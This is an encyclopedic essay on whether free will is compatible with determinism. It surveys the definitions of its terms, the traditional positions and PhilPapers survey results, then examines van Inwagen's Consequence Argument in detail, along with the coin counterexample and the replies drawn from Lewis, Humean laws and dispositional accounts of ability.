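# Whether free will is compatible with determinism, and why the question has more than two answers

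## The question, its terms and the traditional answers

The problem of free will and determinism is whether people could control what they do, in the way that praise and blame seem to presuppose, if the past and the laws of nature had already fixed everything that would ever happen. Suppose that Maria, a juror, raises her hand to vote guilty, and that the state of the universe long before her birth, combined with the laws of nature, ruled out any other outcome. Did she still vote of her own free will? If the defendant turns out to be innocent, would she deserve any blame?

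*Compatibilists* think that people could have free will even in a deterministic world, while *incompatibilists* think that determinism would rule it out. How well this two-sided division describes the dispute depends on what "free will", "determinism" and "compatible" mean, and philosophers disagree about all three.

### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens at every other time. This is the standard definition in the current literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). "Entails" means that if the description and the laws are true, the rest cannot be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* uses P for a proposition that describes the whole universe as it was 100 million years ago, and L for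 all the laws of nature joined into one proposition. Let V be the proposition that Maria raises her hand on Tuesday. If determinism is true and Maria does raise her hand, then P and L together entail V. David Lewis offered a slightly stronger version in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. On his version, any two worlds with our laws that match exactly at one time match exactly at every other time, so no world with our laws shares Maria's whole past but differs in whether she raises her hand.

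Whether determinism is true depends on how the world happens to be, and it could be false in either of two ways. The fundamental laws might be probabilistic, so that P and L fix only a probability, such as 70 per cent, that Maria will raise her hand, though she could still be as much a part of nature as a planet is. Or the laws might not cover everything, for instance if Maria had a non-physical mind whose choices fell under no law. Physicists and philosophers still dispute whether quantum mechanics shows that the laws are probabilistic, since only some interpretations of the theory are deterministic. The answer may matter less than it seems to, because even if individual particles behave by chance, large objects such as jurors' arms might obey deterministic laws, a thesis that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "near determinism". Maria would then face much the same question.

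Indeterminism is the denial of determinism. In *The Dilemma of Determinism*, a lecture given at Harvard in 1884, the philosopher William James illustrated the difference with his walk home, which could take him along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. He asked his audience to imagine that he takes Divinity Avenue, and that the powers governing the universe then annihilate the ten minutes of the walk and put him back at the door of the hall, with everything exactly as it was. An indeterminist can allow that this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist must hold that one of the two walks was impossible from eternity, although James pointed out that nobody looking at them from outside could tell which.

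Determinism is different from fatalism, though the two are easily confused. A fatalist argues that if it was already true in 1900 that Maria would vote guilty, then she had to vote guilty, and so she had no free will. This argument relies only on the truth of the statement, not on laws of nature. Almost all philosophers reject it, because a statement can be true without being necessary. If the statement was true in 1900, it follows that Maria does vote guilty, but not that she lacked the power to keep her hand down. Had she kept it down, a different statement would have been true in 1900. Determinism implies that there are truths about everything Maria will do, but there could be such truths without determinism. An incompatibilist therefore needs an argument based on the laws and the past, not the fatalist's argument.

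In everyday speech, "fatalism" more often means that what will happen will happen no matter what anyone chooses. Determinism does not imply this either. If P and L entail Maria's vote, they also entail the testimony she heard and the hour she spent weighing it, and her vote may well depend on both. If she had believed the alibi, she would have voted the other way.

Determinism does not require that anyone be able to predict the vote. What P and L entail does not depend on whether anyone knows them, and no human being knows either in full. If determinism is true, a mind that knew both and could reason without limit could work out Maria's vote in advance, but people's inability to do so is no evidence against determinism. Successful prediction is no evidence for it either, since Maria's sister might know her well enough to bet correctly on the vote even if the laws left a small chance of a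 surprise. James noticed that determinists in his day cited how well people foresee one another's conduct, while their opponents cited how badly they do, and he thought the evidence worthless on both sides.

The claim that every event has a cause is the hardest of these ideas to separate from determinism, and older writers commonly treated the two as the same. Some teaching material still does. Ted Sider's one-page handout *The Problem of Free Will* defines determinism as the claim that every event is caused by some prior event. But a cause need not guarantee its effect. If the laws are probabilistic, the prosecutor's closing speech might cause Maria's vote by making it much more likely without making it certain. Every event could then have a cause even though determinism was false. (Whether determinism implies that every event has a cause depends on which theory of causation is right.) On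 Sider's definitions, a libertarian, someone who thinks that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, has to say that free actions are uncaused. Some libertarians do say this, but others, such as Robert Kane, hold that free actions have causes that leave the outcome open.

### Free will

"Free will" is harder to define, because the dispute is partly about what it is. Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023) write in *A Companion to Free Will* that a more precise definition is more likely to seem biased to one camp, while a vaguer one makes it more likely that the camps are talking about different things. As a loose working definition, free will is the control over one's actions that is at issue in the debate. Two accounts of that control dominate.

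On one account, free will is the ability to do otherwise, so Maria raised her hand freely only if she could have kept it down. The idea comes naturally because, when we deliberate, several futures seem possible given the same past. Regret shows most clearly how this ability is tied to moral responsibility. If Maria learns that the defendant was innocent and blames herself, she thinks that she should have kept her hand down, and it would be odd to think so unless she could have. Determinism looks like a threat because, given the past and the laws of nature, it leaves her only one possible future.

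On the other account, free will means being the source of what one does. When Maria votes, she controls her arm in a way she does not control her heartbeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains that a heartbeat happens to a person, whereas she produces her own choice. This account ties free will to responsibility because an action reflects on a person only if it came from her. If someone had brainwashed Maria into wanting a conviction, most people would blame whoever did it. Determinism threatens this kind of control too, because if it is true, conditions sufficient for the vote were in place before Maria existed. It is then hard to see how she could be the *ultimate* source of the vote, meaning that something necessary for it began with her.

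A choice can be free on one account but not on the other. Maria might have had a real alternative on Tuesday and still not have been the ultimate source of her choice, so a proof that she could have done otherwise will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks free will requires being the ultimate source.

Most philosophers agree that a person is morally responsible only for what she does with free will. Moral responsibility requires more than causing something: a falling branch can break a windscreen, but nobody can properly blame the branch. Many recent writers go further and use "free will" to mean whatever control a person needs in order to deserve praise or blame for what she did, apart from any good that praising or blaming would do. This usage obscures the fact that freedom and responsibility raise separate questions. Someone could believe that Maria acted freely but also believe, for ethical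 reasons, that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything. Conversely, John Martin Fischer holds that responsibility requires a weaker kind of control than the ability to do otherwise, and that it would be compatible with determinism even if that ability were not.

### How three answers became two

The doctrine that natural causes make one future inevitable goes back at least to the Stoics, but the labels for the responses to it are much newer. James coined "hard determinism" and "soft determinism" in his lecture, and he used "soft" disparagingly. Hard determinists, as he described them, were willing to use words like "fatality" and "bondage of the will". Soft determinists agreed that the past fixes the future but insisted on calling the result freedom.

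The soft determinists were following Thomas Hobbes and David Hume. For Hobbes, a person is free when no external obstacle stops her from doing what she wills, and Hume's account was similar. By that standard Maria voted freely, because nobody held her arm down or forced it up, whether or not the past settled what she would want. James thought this changed the subject. He accepted that people are sometimes free in Hobbes's sense, but he wanted to know whether another choice could have occurred in place of the one that did, and he called the soft determinists' talk of true freedom a "quagmire of evasion". Compatibilists still face a version of this complaint. The usual reply, which Daniel Dennett made famous in the 1980s, is that determinism leaves the freedom worth wanting intact, and that James was asking for something nobody needs.

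Libertarianism is the third traditional answer. According to Campbell and colleagues, philosophers reached the three positions by asking whether determinism is true and whether ordinary people have free will. Hard determinists answer yes to the first question and no to the second, soft determinists answer yes to both, and libertarians answer no to the first and yes to the second. Nobody named the remaining combination, that determinism is false and people still lack free will, although the editors suggest that "hard indeterminist" would fit.

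This way of sorting has a worse defect than the missing name, because it can classify people as libertarians even if they reject libertarianism's distinctive claim that free will requires determinism to be false. For example, a philosopher might think that quantum mechanics has refuted determinism and that people have free will, but that the first fact has nothing to do with the second. She would count as a libertarian because she answers no to determinism and yes to free will.

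The words "compatibilism" and "incompatibilism" came some eighty years after James. Keith Lehrer, who has been publishing on free will since 1960 (Campbell and Lehrer, *Keith Lehrer on Compatibilism*, 2018), appears to have coined both, and Peter van Inwagen popularised them with *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Van Inwagen wrote that he had "no use" for the older terms "soft determinism" and "hard determinism", in a passage reproduced on the teaching site Peped (*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, 2012). He also wanted to drop "libertarianism" and use only four expressions, which Peped lists as "the free-will thesis" (that people have free will), "determinism", "compatibilism" and "incompatibilism".

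The change let philosophers continue the argument without waiting for physics. Testing hard determinism requires finding out whether determinism is true, but philosophers can decide whether free will and determinism are compatible by working out what each involves. In terms of possible worlds, a compatibilist holds that at least one world in which determinism is true contains people with free will, and an incompatibilist holds that none does. A compatibilist can therefore be undecided about determinism, and can even think that people in fact have no free will.

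Two answers seemed enough at the time because both camps assumed that free will is an ability to do otherwise and that human beings could at least possibly have it. Philosophers have since challenged both assumptions. Impossibilists, who think that free will is impossible for beings like us whatever the laws of nature are, fit awkwardly into either camp.

### Three separate questions

Sider sets out the problem as three claims that each seem true but cannot all be true: people sometimes act freely, determinism is true, and free action is incompatible with determinism. Each traditional theory rejects one claim and keeps the other two, but a philosopher can also reject two or all three. Of the eight ways to accept or reject the three claims, only accepting all of them is contradictory, which leaves seven consistent positions.

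| Do people have free will? | Is determinism true? | Could both be true? | Traditional name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Soft determinism |
| Yes | No | No | Libertarianism |
| No | Yes | No | Hard determinism |
| Yes | No | Yes | None |
| No | No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | None |
| No | No | Yes | None |

The fourth row is the view of the philosopher in the quantum mechanics example, and it is an ordinary one. The last two rows are coherent, though they look stranger. Someone might think that free will could exist in a deterministic world but that people lack it for an unrelated reason, perhaps because they understand their own motives too poorly. A philosopher can also leave any of the columns blank. Derk Pereboom, for example, argues that people lack the free will needed to deserve blame whether or not determinism is true, so he need not fill in the second column.

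The best-known figures on what philosophers believe combine these questions. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, David Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the second PhilPapers Survey, which they ran online in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it, so the results may over-represent those who like answering surveys. The question on free will offered "libertarianism", "no free will" and "compatibilism". Of the 1,758 people who answered it, 59.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8 per cent libertarianism and 11.2 per cent no free will, according to PhilPapers' *Free will* page. Another 4.6 per cent were undecided, and 2.5 per cent found the question too unclear to answer.

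Support for compatibilism has probably grown slightly. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing these percentages with those from their first survey, in 2009, because the later survey reached a much broader population and counted answers differently. Among comparable departments, with answers counted the same way, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, while libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8 and "no free will" from 12.2 to 10.0.

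The three options, however, answer different questions. "Compatibilism" is an answer to whether free will and determinism could go together, and "no free will" is an answer to whether people have free will. "Libertarianism" answers both and also implies that determinism is false. A compatibilist who thinks that people lack free will would have to choose two options, which the survey permitted, but an incompatibilist with no opinion on whether determinism is true had no suitable option. The results therefore don't show how many philosophers think that determinism would rule out free will. Libertarians, at about 19 per cent, think so by definition. Adding everyone who chose "no free will" brings the figure to about 30 per cent, but some of those may have reasons that don't involve determinism. Four of the respondents who wrote in their own view used the word "incompatibilism".

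## The ability to do otherwise and the Consequence Argument

If determinism is true, Maria's vote is a consequence of the laws of nature and of how things stood long before she was born. She has no say in how things stood then or in what the laws are. So it seems that she has no say in their consequences either, including her vote. This is the Consequence Argument, which philosophers widely regard as the best argument for incompatibilism.

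Carl Ginet published an early form of the Consequence Argument in 1966, and *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) developed it further. Van Inwagen's 1983 book contains three formal versions, which he intended as statements of one basic argument. All three concern the ability to do otherwise, which is all he means by "free will" in *Ginet's Principle* (2025). He complains there that colleagues who add further requirements have made a useful technical term ambiguous.

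### The formal argument

The third version in the book has attracted the most discussion. In it, van Inwagen uses Np to mean "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield later explained having a choice about whether p as being able to act in a way that would ensure that p is false. N applies to the truth that the Sun is larger than the Earth, because nobody has ever been able to ensure that this is false. If Caesar could have turned back, N doesn't apply to the truth that he crossed the Rubicon. N is weaker than logical necessity, since a Sun smaller than the Earth involves no contradiction.

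Two more symbols come from ordinary logic. □p means that p is logically necessary. p → q means "if p, then q" in a thin sense, on which the whole is false only when p is true and q is false. Van Inwagen then proposed two rules:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hard to dispute, because no one has a choice about whether a logical truth holds. Beta says that if no one has a choice about a fact, and no one has a choice about whether that fact leads to a second, then no one has a choice about the second. In van Inwagen's example, no one has a choice about whether the Sun explodes in 2000, and no one has a choice about whether, if it does, all life on Earth ends that year. By beta, no one has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends that year.

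As before, P stands for the state of the universe long before people existed, L for the laws of nature, and V for the proposition that Maria raises her hand. Assume that determinism is true and that Maria raises her hand.

1. □((P & L) → V). Determinism implies this.
2. □(P → (L → V)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(P → (L → V)). This follows from step 2 by alpha.
4. NP. This is a premise: no one has a choice about the remote past.
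5. N(L → V). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by beta.
6. NL. This is a premise: no one has a choice about the laws.
7. NV. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by beta.

So no one, including Maria, has or ever had a choice about whether she raises her hand. The proof doesn't depend on what V is about, so the same steps work for every truth about what anyone does.

A much shorter argument mistakenly concludes from step 1 and the truth of P and L that V is logically necessary. This repeats the fatalist's error, since a necessary link between two truths doesn't make either of them necessary. The Consequence Argument avoids the error because it starts from the stronger claim that no one has any choice about P and L. It needs beta to show that no one has any choice about V either, so its success depends on whether beta is valid.

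### The coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson refuted the Consequence Argument's original pair of rules with an example about a coin. Suppose that Maria has a fair coin that nobody ever tosses, though she could have tossed it. No one has a choice about the fact that the coin does not land heads, because no one can ensure that a fair coin lands heads. For the same reason, no one has a choice about the fact that it does not land tails. But Maria does have a choice about the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it.

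So N can apply to each of two truths without applying to their conjunction. But alpha and beta together imply that this can't happen. Since p → (q → (p & q)) is a logical truth, alpha implies that no one has a choice about it. Given Np, beta then yields N(q → (p & q)), and given Nq as well, it yields N(p & q). In the coin example, Np and Nq are true but N(p & q) is false. Since alpha seems safe, most philosophers reject beta. Van Inwagen conceded the point in 2000.

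Erik Carlson used the coin to construct a direct counterexample to beta. No one has a choice about whether the coin fails to land heads. Nor does anyone have a choice about the conditional "if the coin does not land heads, it is not tossed", because making it false would require the coin to be tossed and land tails. Beta then implies that no one has a choice about whether the coin stays untossed, but Maria plainly does.

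The example depends on a view about what would have happened. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) defends the original rule using Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, statements about what would have been the case. On that theory, if Maria had tossed the coin, either it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails, even if nobody could ever find out which. If it would have landed heads, then Maria could have done something that would have led to heads, so in one sense she had a choice about whether the coin landed heads. Beta is valid if one accepts both Stalnaker's theory and that sense of "choice". But few people would say that Maria can choose how a fair coin lands, so incompatibilists have mostly preferred to repair the argument.

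Finch and Warfield changed the rule. Theirs allows the inference from Np to Nq only if p *entails* q, so that □(p → q) replaces N(p → q). The coin does no damage here, since failing to land heads doesn't entail staying in a pocket. The argument also becomes much shorter:

1. N(P & L). Premise.
2. □((P & L) → V). Determinism implies this.
3. NV. This follows from steps 1 and 2 by the new rule.

N(P & L) is a stronger premise than NP and NL. The coin example shows that it doesn't follow from them, so Finch and Warfield have to defend it separately. Their first defence is a principle about the "broad past": no one has a choice about anything that was already made true before anyone could act freely. They take P & L to be such a truth. Their second defence is that the coin is a special case, and Turner (2009) explains why in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Naturalism*. Tossing the coin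 *might* have falsified "it does not land heads", might have falsified "it does not land tails", and *would* have falsified their conjunction. Nothing Maria could do on Tuesday even might have falsified the description of the remote past, and the same seems true of the laws. So the coin gives no reason to doubt that she has no choice about P & L.

Van Inwagen's repair keeps beta but changes what N means. He calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that, had he or she done so, it might have been false. Tossing the coin might have resulted in heads, so "the coin does not land heads" is not untouchable and the counterexample fails. With this definition, beta follows from the standard logic of counterfactuals, as Hausmann (2025) shows in *How to Make Beta Better*. Finch and Warfield's rule also follows, and its proof is simple. Suppose that P & L would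 still have been true no matter what people had done, out of everything they were able to do. If P & L entails V, then V would still have been true as well.

A rival definition replaces "might have been false" with "would have been false". Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, shows that this definition conflicts with the ordinary judgment about the coin, which is that even if it had been tossed and had landed heads, the person tossing it would have had no choice about that. On the usual logic of counterfactuals, if someone tosses a coin and it lands heads, then it is true that it would land heads if she tossed it. The rival definition therefore implies that she had a choice about its landing heads.

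The argument can thus be made valid, but the repairs change its starting premise. Nearly everyone accepts that no one can change the laws of nature. The new premise is that no one can do anything such that, if she did it, the past or the laws might have been different, and it is less obvious that people have a common-sense view about that.

### "She would have, had she chosen to"

The oldest compatibilist reply, which Hume suggested and A. J. Ayer defended in the 1950s, is that "Maria was able to keep her hand down" means that she would have kept it down if she had chosen to. Determinism doesn't threaten this conditional, which is about what would have followed from a different choice. The conditional may well be true, since nobody was holding her arm up.

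On this account, the premises of the Consequence Argument are true and its conclusion is false. Maria would fail if she tried to change the remote past or the laws, but she would succeed if she tried to keep her hand down. So the rule that transfers powerlessness from the past and the laws to her vote is invalid. Finch and Warfield's version also fails, because trying to keep her hand down isn't trying to change the past, even if keeping it down would have required a different past.

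The conditional analysis handles most cases sensibly. It implies that Maria could have kept her hand down but could not have moved it faster than light, however hard she tried. The familiar objection, as Beebee (2003) reports it in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, is that a determined agent could not have made the other choice. Even if Maria would have kept her hand down had she chosen to, it is hard to see how this shows that she could have done so if the past and the laws ruled out that choice.

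A compatibilist might call this retort question-begging, since it assumes that determinism takes away the ability to choose. A counterexample that doesn't rely on determinism is therefore more damaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father, unaware of this, brings home a blond Labrador puppy and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. Surely she was not able to pick up the blond one, because she couldn't even want to. Yet if she had wanted to, she would have picked it up, since she would not then have had the condition that prevented her. The analysis therefore implies that she had an ability she lacked.

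Adding that Danielle must also have been able to want the blond puppy doesn't help, because that ability needs an analysis too. If the analysis is that she would have wanted it had she chosen to want it, the same question comes up about that choice. Few compatibilists now defend the simple version of the analysis. Incompatibilists also argue that beta (or its replacement) is more plausible than any analysis of "able" that conflicts with it, and this response gained force because compatibilists could not agree on an analysis.

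Michael Slote attacked the rule in a different way in 1982. He argued that when we call something unavoidable for a person, we mean that it comes about without involving her agency, as the state of the universe before her birth did. Maria's vote comes about through her own deliberation, so it is a mistake to call the vote unavoidable because that earlier state was. Slote may well be right about the everyday word "unavoidable". But van Inwagen's revised definition has no condition about whether a fact bypasses anyone's agency, and the inference is provable on that definition. An incompatibilist can concede Slote's point about the word and still ask whether the premise is true.

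### Letting the past be different

Suppose that determinism is true and that Maria raised her hand but was able to keep it down. If she had kept it down, P & L would have been false, because P & L entails that she raised it. So either the past or the laws would have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on arguments for incompatibilism points out that everyone has to choose between these options, whatever they think about free will, because everyone needs some account of what would have happened in a deterministic world if things had gone otherwise.

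Compatibilists such as John Perry challenge the premise about the past. They distinguish the ability to change the past, which would be magic, from the ability to do something that one would have done only if the past had been different. A person might correctly say that if she were dancing on the French Riviera, she would be a lot richer than she is. She means that she would have needed the money first, not that dancing there would make her rich. In the same way, if Maria had kept her hand down, something earlier would have been different, but keeping it down would not have caused the difference.

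Graham (2017), reviewing van Inwagen's *Thinking about Free Will*, offers an example that doesn't assume determinism. Alice doesn't press a button in front of her because she has no desire at all to press it. She says that she was able to press it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand, since otherwise she would have had no reason to press it. Alice was therefore able to do something such that, had she done it, the recent past would have been slightly different, but nobody would conclude from this that she has power over the past.

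Van Inwagen would deny that Alice was able to press the button. He has long argued that people are rarely able to do otherwise than they do, and that someone with no desire to do something isn't able to do it. Graham finds this less plausible than the conclusion it is meant to avoid, and he seems right, because people don't ordinarily lose the ability to press a button whenever they don't want to press it. Still, Alice's case involves a difference of a moment or two, whereas if determinism is true and the laws stay exactly as they are, a world in which Maria keeps her hand down differs from ours all the way back to the Big Bang.

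Van Inwagen argues against that larger claim by appealing to Ginet's principle, "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past". He names the actual past "Clio". If Maria could have kept her hand down while the laws stayed the same, then she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, she could have said truly, "Clio is not the actual past". Van Inwagen thinks nobody could have such an ability, though he allows that those who disagree aren't denying the obvious.

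A compatibilist can explain why the past seems fixed without accepting Ginet's principle. Causes come before their effects, so Maria's choices can affect Wednesday but can't affect Monday. This explains why nobody deliberates about what to have done yesterday, but this explanation doesn't imply that she is able to do only what would continue the actual past.

### Breaking a law, and doing what would have required a broken law

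David Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument focused on the laws of nature. He gave it in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), which van Inwagen considers the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism. Lewis took the argument as an attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity by showing that if a determined person has the ordinary ability to move her hand, she must also have an incredible ability to change the past or break the laws of nature. He replied that the ordinary ability doesn't imply the incredible one.

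His reply draws on his theory of counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened if Maria had kept her hand down, we consider the possible world most like ours in which she keeps it down. Likeness depends first on avoiding large and widespread violations of our laws, then on matching our world's history exactly for as long as possible, and less on avoiding small violations. Beebee illustrates the trade-off with a person who is at her desk and could be at the pub in ten minutes. In one world she stays at the desk until the last instant, vanishes, and reappears in the pub doorway. In another, a few extra neurons fire after five minutes, she feels a strong desire for beer, and she walks there. The second world departs from ours earlier but needs a much smaller violation of our laws, so it is arguably closer.

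Lewis's "miracle" is an event that conflicts with our laws but not with the slightly different laws of the world where it happens. So if Maria had kept her hand down, history would have been the same until shortly before her decision, then some tiny event that our laws exclude would have occurred, and everything after that would have unfolded lawfully.

Two abilities now need to be kept apart. Beebee calls them weak and strong.

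- A person has a *weak* ability if she can do something such that, were she to do it, a law would have been broken, though neither by her act nor by anything it caused.
- A person has a *strong* ability if she can do something that would itself be, or would cause, a law-breaking event, such as throwing a stone faster than light.

Lewis claimed that determined people have weak abilities but no strong ones. The premise that no one has a choice about the laws is therefore ambiguous. If it rules out only strong abilities, it is true, but it doesn't follow that Maria was unable to keep her hand down. If it also rules out weak abilities, the conclusion follows, but Lewis rejected the premise. This is why, as Šuster notes in *Arguing about Free Will*, it isn't simple to say which part of the argument Lewis meant to deny. He denies that the laws are fixed if the premise is about weak abilities, and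 he denies rule beta if it is about strong ones.

Van Inwagen replies that even weak abilities are incredible. Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws of nature already settle that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. The next day Sophie, a soft determinist, tells Tim that he ought to have stopped at two. She has to say that he was able to stop, and so was able to prevent something that was causally bound to happen. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who could do that could work miracles. The act needn't look impossible in itself. Being in Jerusalem isn't contrary to the laws of nature, but someone in Belgrade who claimed to be able to be there thirty seconds from now would be claiming miraculous powers.

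*Are we free to work miracles?* objects that this stretches the word "miracle" too far, because the lawful effects of a miracle are not themselves miracles. If a few neurons had fired contrary to our laws and Tim had then put down his glass in the usual way, putting it down would not have been a miracle. Graham argues, relatedly, that our firm intuition is that we can't *make it the case* that a law is broken, either by causing the breach or by doing something that is itself the breach. He thinks we have no firm intuitions about abilities whose exercise would only have accompanied a breach caused by something else.

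Van Inwagen is willing to give up the word "miracle", because he has another example that doesn't need it. In it, you are a soft determinist who has somehow come to believe that the past and the laws settle that you will answer "Yes" to an important question next week. Your best friend, whose life depends on your answer, begs you to promise to say "No". You reply that you can't honestly promise, because you wouldn't be able to keep your word. Your friend, also a soft determinist, points out that by your own philosophy nothing you believe about next week shows that you will be *unable* to say "No". Van Inwagen asks what reason you could then give for refusing.

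You could say that you refuse because you know you won't keep the promise, whether or not you could. This is a good reason, since it is dishonest to promise what you know you won't do, but the answer still sounds wrong. "I could save your life, but I know that I won't" is what a callous person would say, and you are not callous, since you may want very badly to say "No". The example is van Inwagen's best support for his premise, because it tests the notion of ability in a setting where people use it. It is not decisive, because hardly anyone has ever known such a thing about a future choice, and intuitions about so strange a situation may not be reliable.

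Beebee (2003) raises a different difficulty for Lewis. She imagines deciding at the last moment not to raise her hand to bid at an auction. On Lewis's view she was able to raise it, and if she had, a small law-breaking event would have happened first. Beebee asks why that event couldn't have been her decision to raise it. Lewis said that the miracle would not have been any act of his, because an act missing from actual history can't begin until history has already diverged. If that were a good reason, it would apply to every event missing from actual history, including the miracle itself, which would then need an earlier miracle, and so on without end. Some divergence has to come first, and nothing in Lewis's theory prevents it from being a decision. If it can be a decision, an ordinary ability to decide would be a strong ability, which Lewis said nobody has.

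In a later conference paper, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee sides with Lewis against van Inwagen's claim that acting freely in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. She still thinks that Lewis's view of laws leaves him unable to rule such abilities out, and that to do so he needs a broadly conditional account of ability, the kind that incompatibilists tend to reject. Lewis may have felt the need for some such account himself. When he died in 2001, his papers included an outline of a theory of ability, on which Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle have published a commentary. According to the theory, a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". The theory supports compatibilism only if the past and the laws don't count as obstacles.

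### Laws that only summarise what happens

These disagreements rest on a question about what laws of nature are. On the *necessitarian* view, laws govern events: things fall because a law requires it. On the *Humean* view, laws describe regularities in what happens but don't govern it. In Lewis's more sophisticated version, they are roughly the deepest and most explanatory of those regularities. On this view, the laws depend on what happens and don't determine it in any sense that involves pushing or constraining.

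Beebee and Alfred Mele argued in 2002 that a Humean about laws can reject a premise of the Consequence Argument. If the laws summarise the whole history of the universe, which includes Maria's vote, then L is true partly because of what she does on Tuesday, so in a sense the laws are up to her. The view also removes one reason Finch and Warfield gave for their premise, which was that P & L was made true in the remote past. On a Humean view, L was not made true then, because it depends on events that had not yet happened.

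A single exception makes a strict regularity false, so it is a weak reply for an incompatibilist to say that a pattern running through the entire universe can't depend on one juror. A better reply is that the Humean view gives people too much power. Common sense holds that the laws of nature limit what we can do. Maria can't move her hand faster than light, for example, because of physics. Van Inwagen's argument assumes little more about laws than this. If laws are only summaries, why can she do things that would have made one summary false but not things that would have made another false? Beebee presses this point even though it counts against her own side. She argues that on a Humean view, weak abilities are plausible but there is no reason to deny strong ones, while on a necessitarian view there is every reason to deny both. Neither view makes it look natural to accept weak abilities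 and deny strong ones, as Lewis does.

An incompatibilist can also reject the Humean view, as many philosophers do for reasons unconnected with free will. They find it odd that a law could explain an event that is part of what makes the law true. So the Humean reply depends on a disputed theory in the philosophy of science. But an incompatibilist who relies on the necessitarian view also depends on a disputed theory, and the Consequence Argument was supposed to start from premises that everyone must accept.

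### Abilities as dispositions

The remaining reply is an attempt to correct the conditional analysis. A wine glass kept in a padded box is fragile even if it never breaks. Its fragility is a disposition that depends on its internal structure, and we test for it by asking what would happen to a glass with that structure if someone dropped it. Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara each propose that the ability to do otherwise works in much the same way. Vihvelin takes it to be a bundle of dispositions.

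To find out whether Maria was able to keep her hand down, we hold fixed whatever in her underlies her capacity to weigh reasons and control her arm. We consider a range of situations in which that capacity operates without interference, such as ones where the evidence is weaker or she tries to vote the other way. If she keeps her hand down in enough of them, she was able to keep it down on Tuesday, even though she didn't. Vihvelin sees no reason to restrict the test to situations with exactly the same past and laws, just as we wouldn't test whether a glass is fragile by considering only situations in which it stays in its box.

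The dispositional test correctly implies that Danielle can't pick up the blond puppy. On the simple analysis, her ability depends on what she would do if she wanted the puppy, but supposing that she wants it removes her condition. The dispositional test holds the condition fixed because it is part of what she is like.

Van Inwagen himself supplies an analogy that helps the dispositionalist. Suppose the past and the laws settle that a certain pane of window glass will never break. It would still break if a brick hit it. There is no paradox, because in that case the past and the laws would not have settled that it never would. He attributes this reasoning to an imaginary compatibilist, as a sensible way of defending abilities that are bound never to be exercised. He also rejects an argument by his teacher Richard Taylor, who said that if anyone could prevent a causally determined event, we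 could fairly demand to see it done. The same demand would refute everyone's free will, since nobody can obey the command "Do something that you are not actually going to do". But it doesn't follow that there is no particular thing a person is able to do and isn't going to do.

Incompatibilists reply that Maria needed the opportunity to keep her hand down in the circumstances she was actually in, not just the disposition. A strong swimmer chained to the side of a pool keeps every disposition that makes her a swimmer, but she can't swim now. If Maria's circumstances include the whole past and the laws, determinism leaves her no opportunity to keep her hand down. A dispositionalist will say that the chain is an obstacle and the past is not, because nothing was holding Maria's arm up or interfering with her judgement. So the two sides return to their original disagreement about what to hold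 fixed.

The test also faces an objection from within compatibilism. It considers only situations in which the capacity operates without interference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on compatibilism questions whether a dispositionalist is entitled to that restriction. The problem arises in Frankfurt's cases, in which someone stands ready to intervene if an agent is about to change his mind. John Martin Fischer thinks that tests of this kind tell us about the control a person exercises in doing what she does, but don't show that she was free to do anything else.

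### What the argument establishes

The Consequence Argument doesn't show that anyone lacks free will, because it doesn't show that determinism is true. It also doesn't count against Fischer's view that people can be morally responsible without being able to do otherwise.

The usual version of the argument does not quite establish incompatibilism. Incompatibilism is a claim about every possible deterministic world, but P describes a time before there were any people, and some possible worlds have no such time. Joseph Keim Campbell imagined an Adam who exists from the first moment of the universe, so that there is no remote past to limit his freedom. Waldrop therefore notes that the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that, in the actual world, either determinism is false or no one has free will.

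Van Inwagen's latest version doesn't have this gap. It concerns the worlds that might have been actual if someone had done something they were able to do. He assumes that all such worlds have the same laws as ours and that each is exactly like ours at some moment. If our world is deterministic, no other possible world can meet both conditions, so nobody is able to do anything except what they actually do. The assumptions don't refer to a time before people existed, and van Inwagen argues that if they are true, they are necessarily true. But they are slightly weaker and more exact forms of Ginet's principle and its counterpart for laws, and they are what compatibilists deny.

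The dispute therefore depends on how we read the premise about the past and the laws. It could mean that nobody can cause the past or the laws to be different. Almost everyone accepts this, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. It could also mean that nobody is able to do anything that would have required a different past or different laws. The conclusion does follow from this second reading, but a compatibilist who believes that Maria could have kept her hand down already rejects the premise when it is read this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on arguments for incompatibilism concludes that the Consequence Argument fails to show that compatibilism is absurd, although it describes the second reading as a simple and natural way to understand the limits on what we can do.

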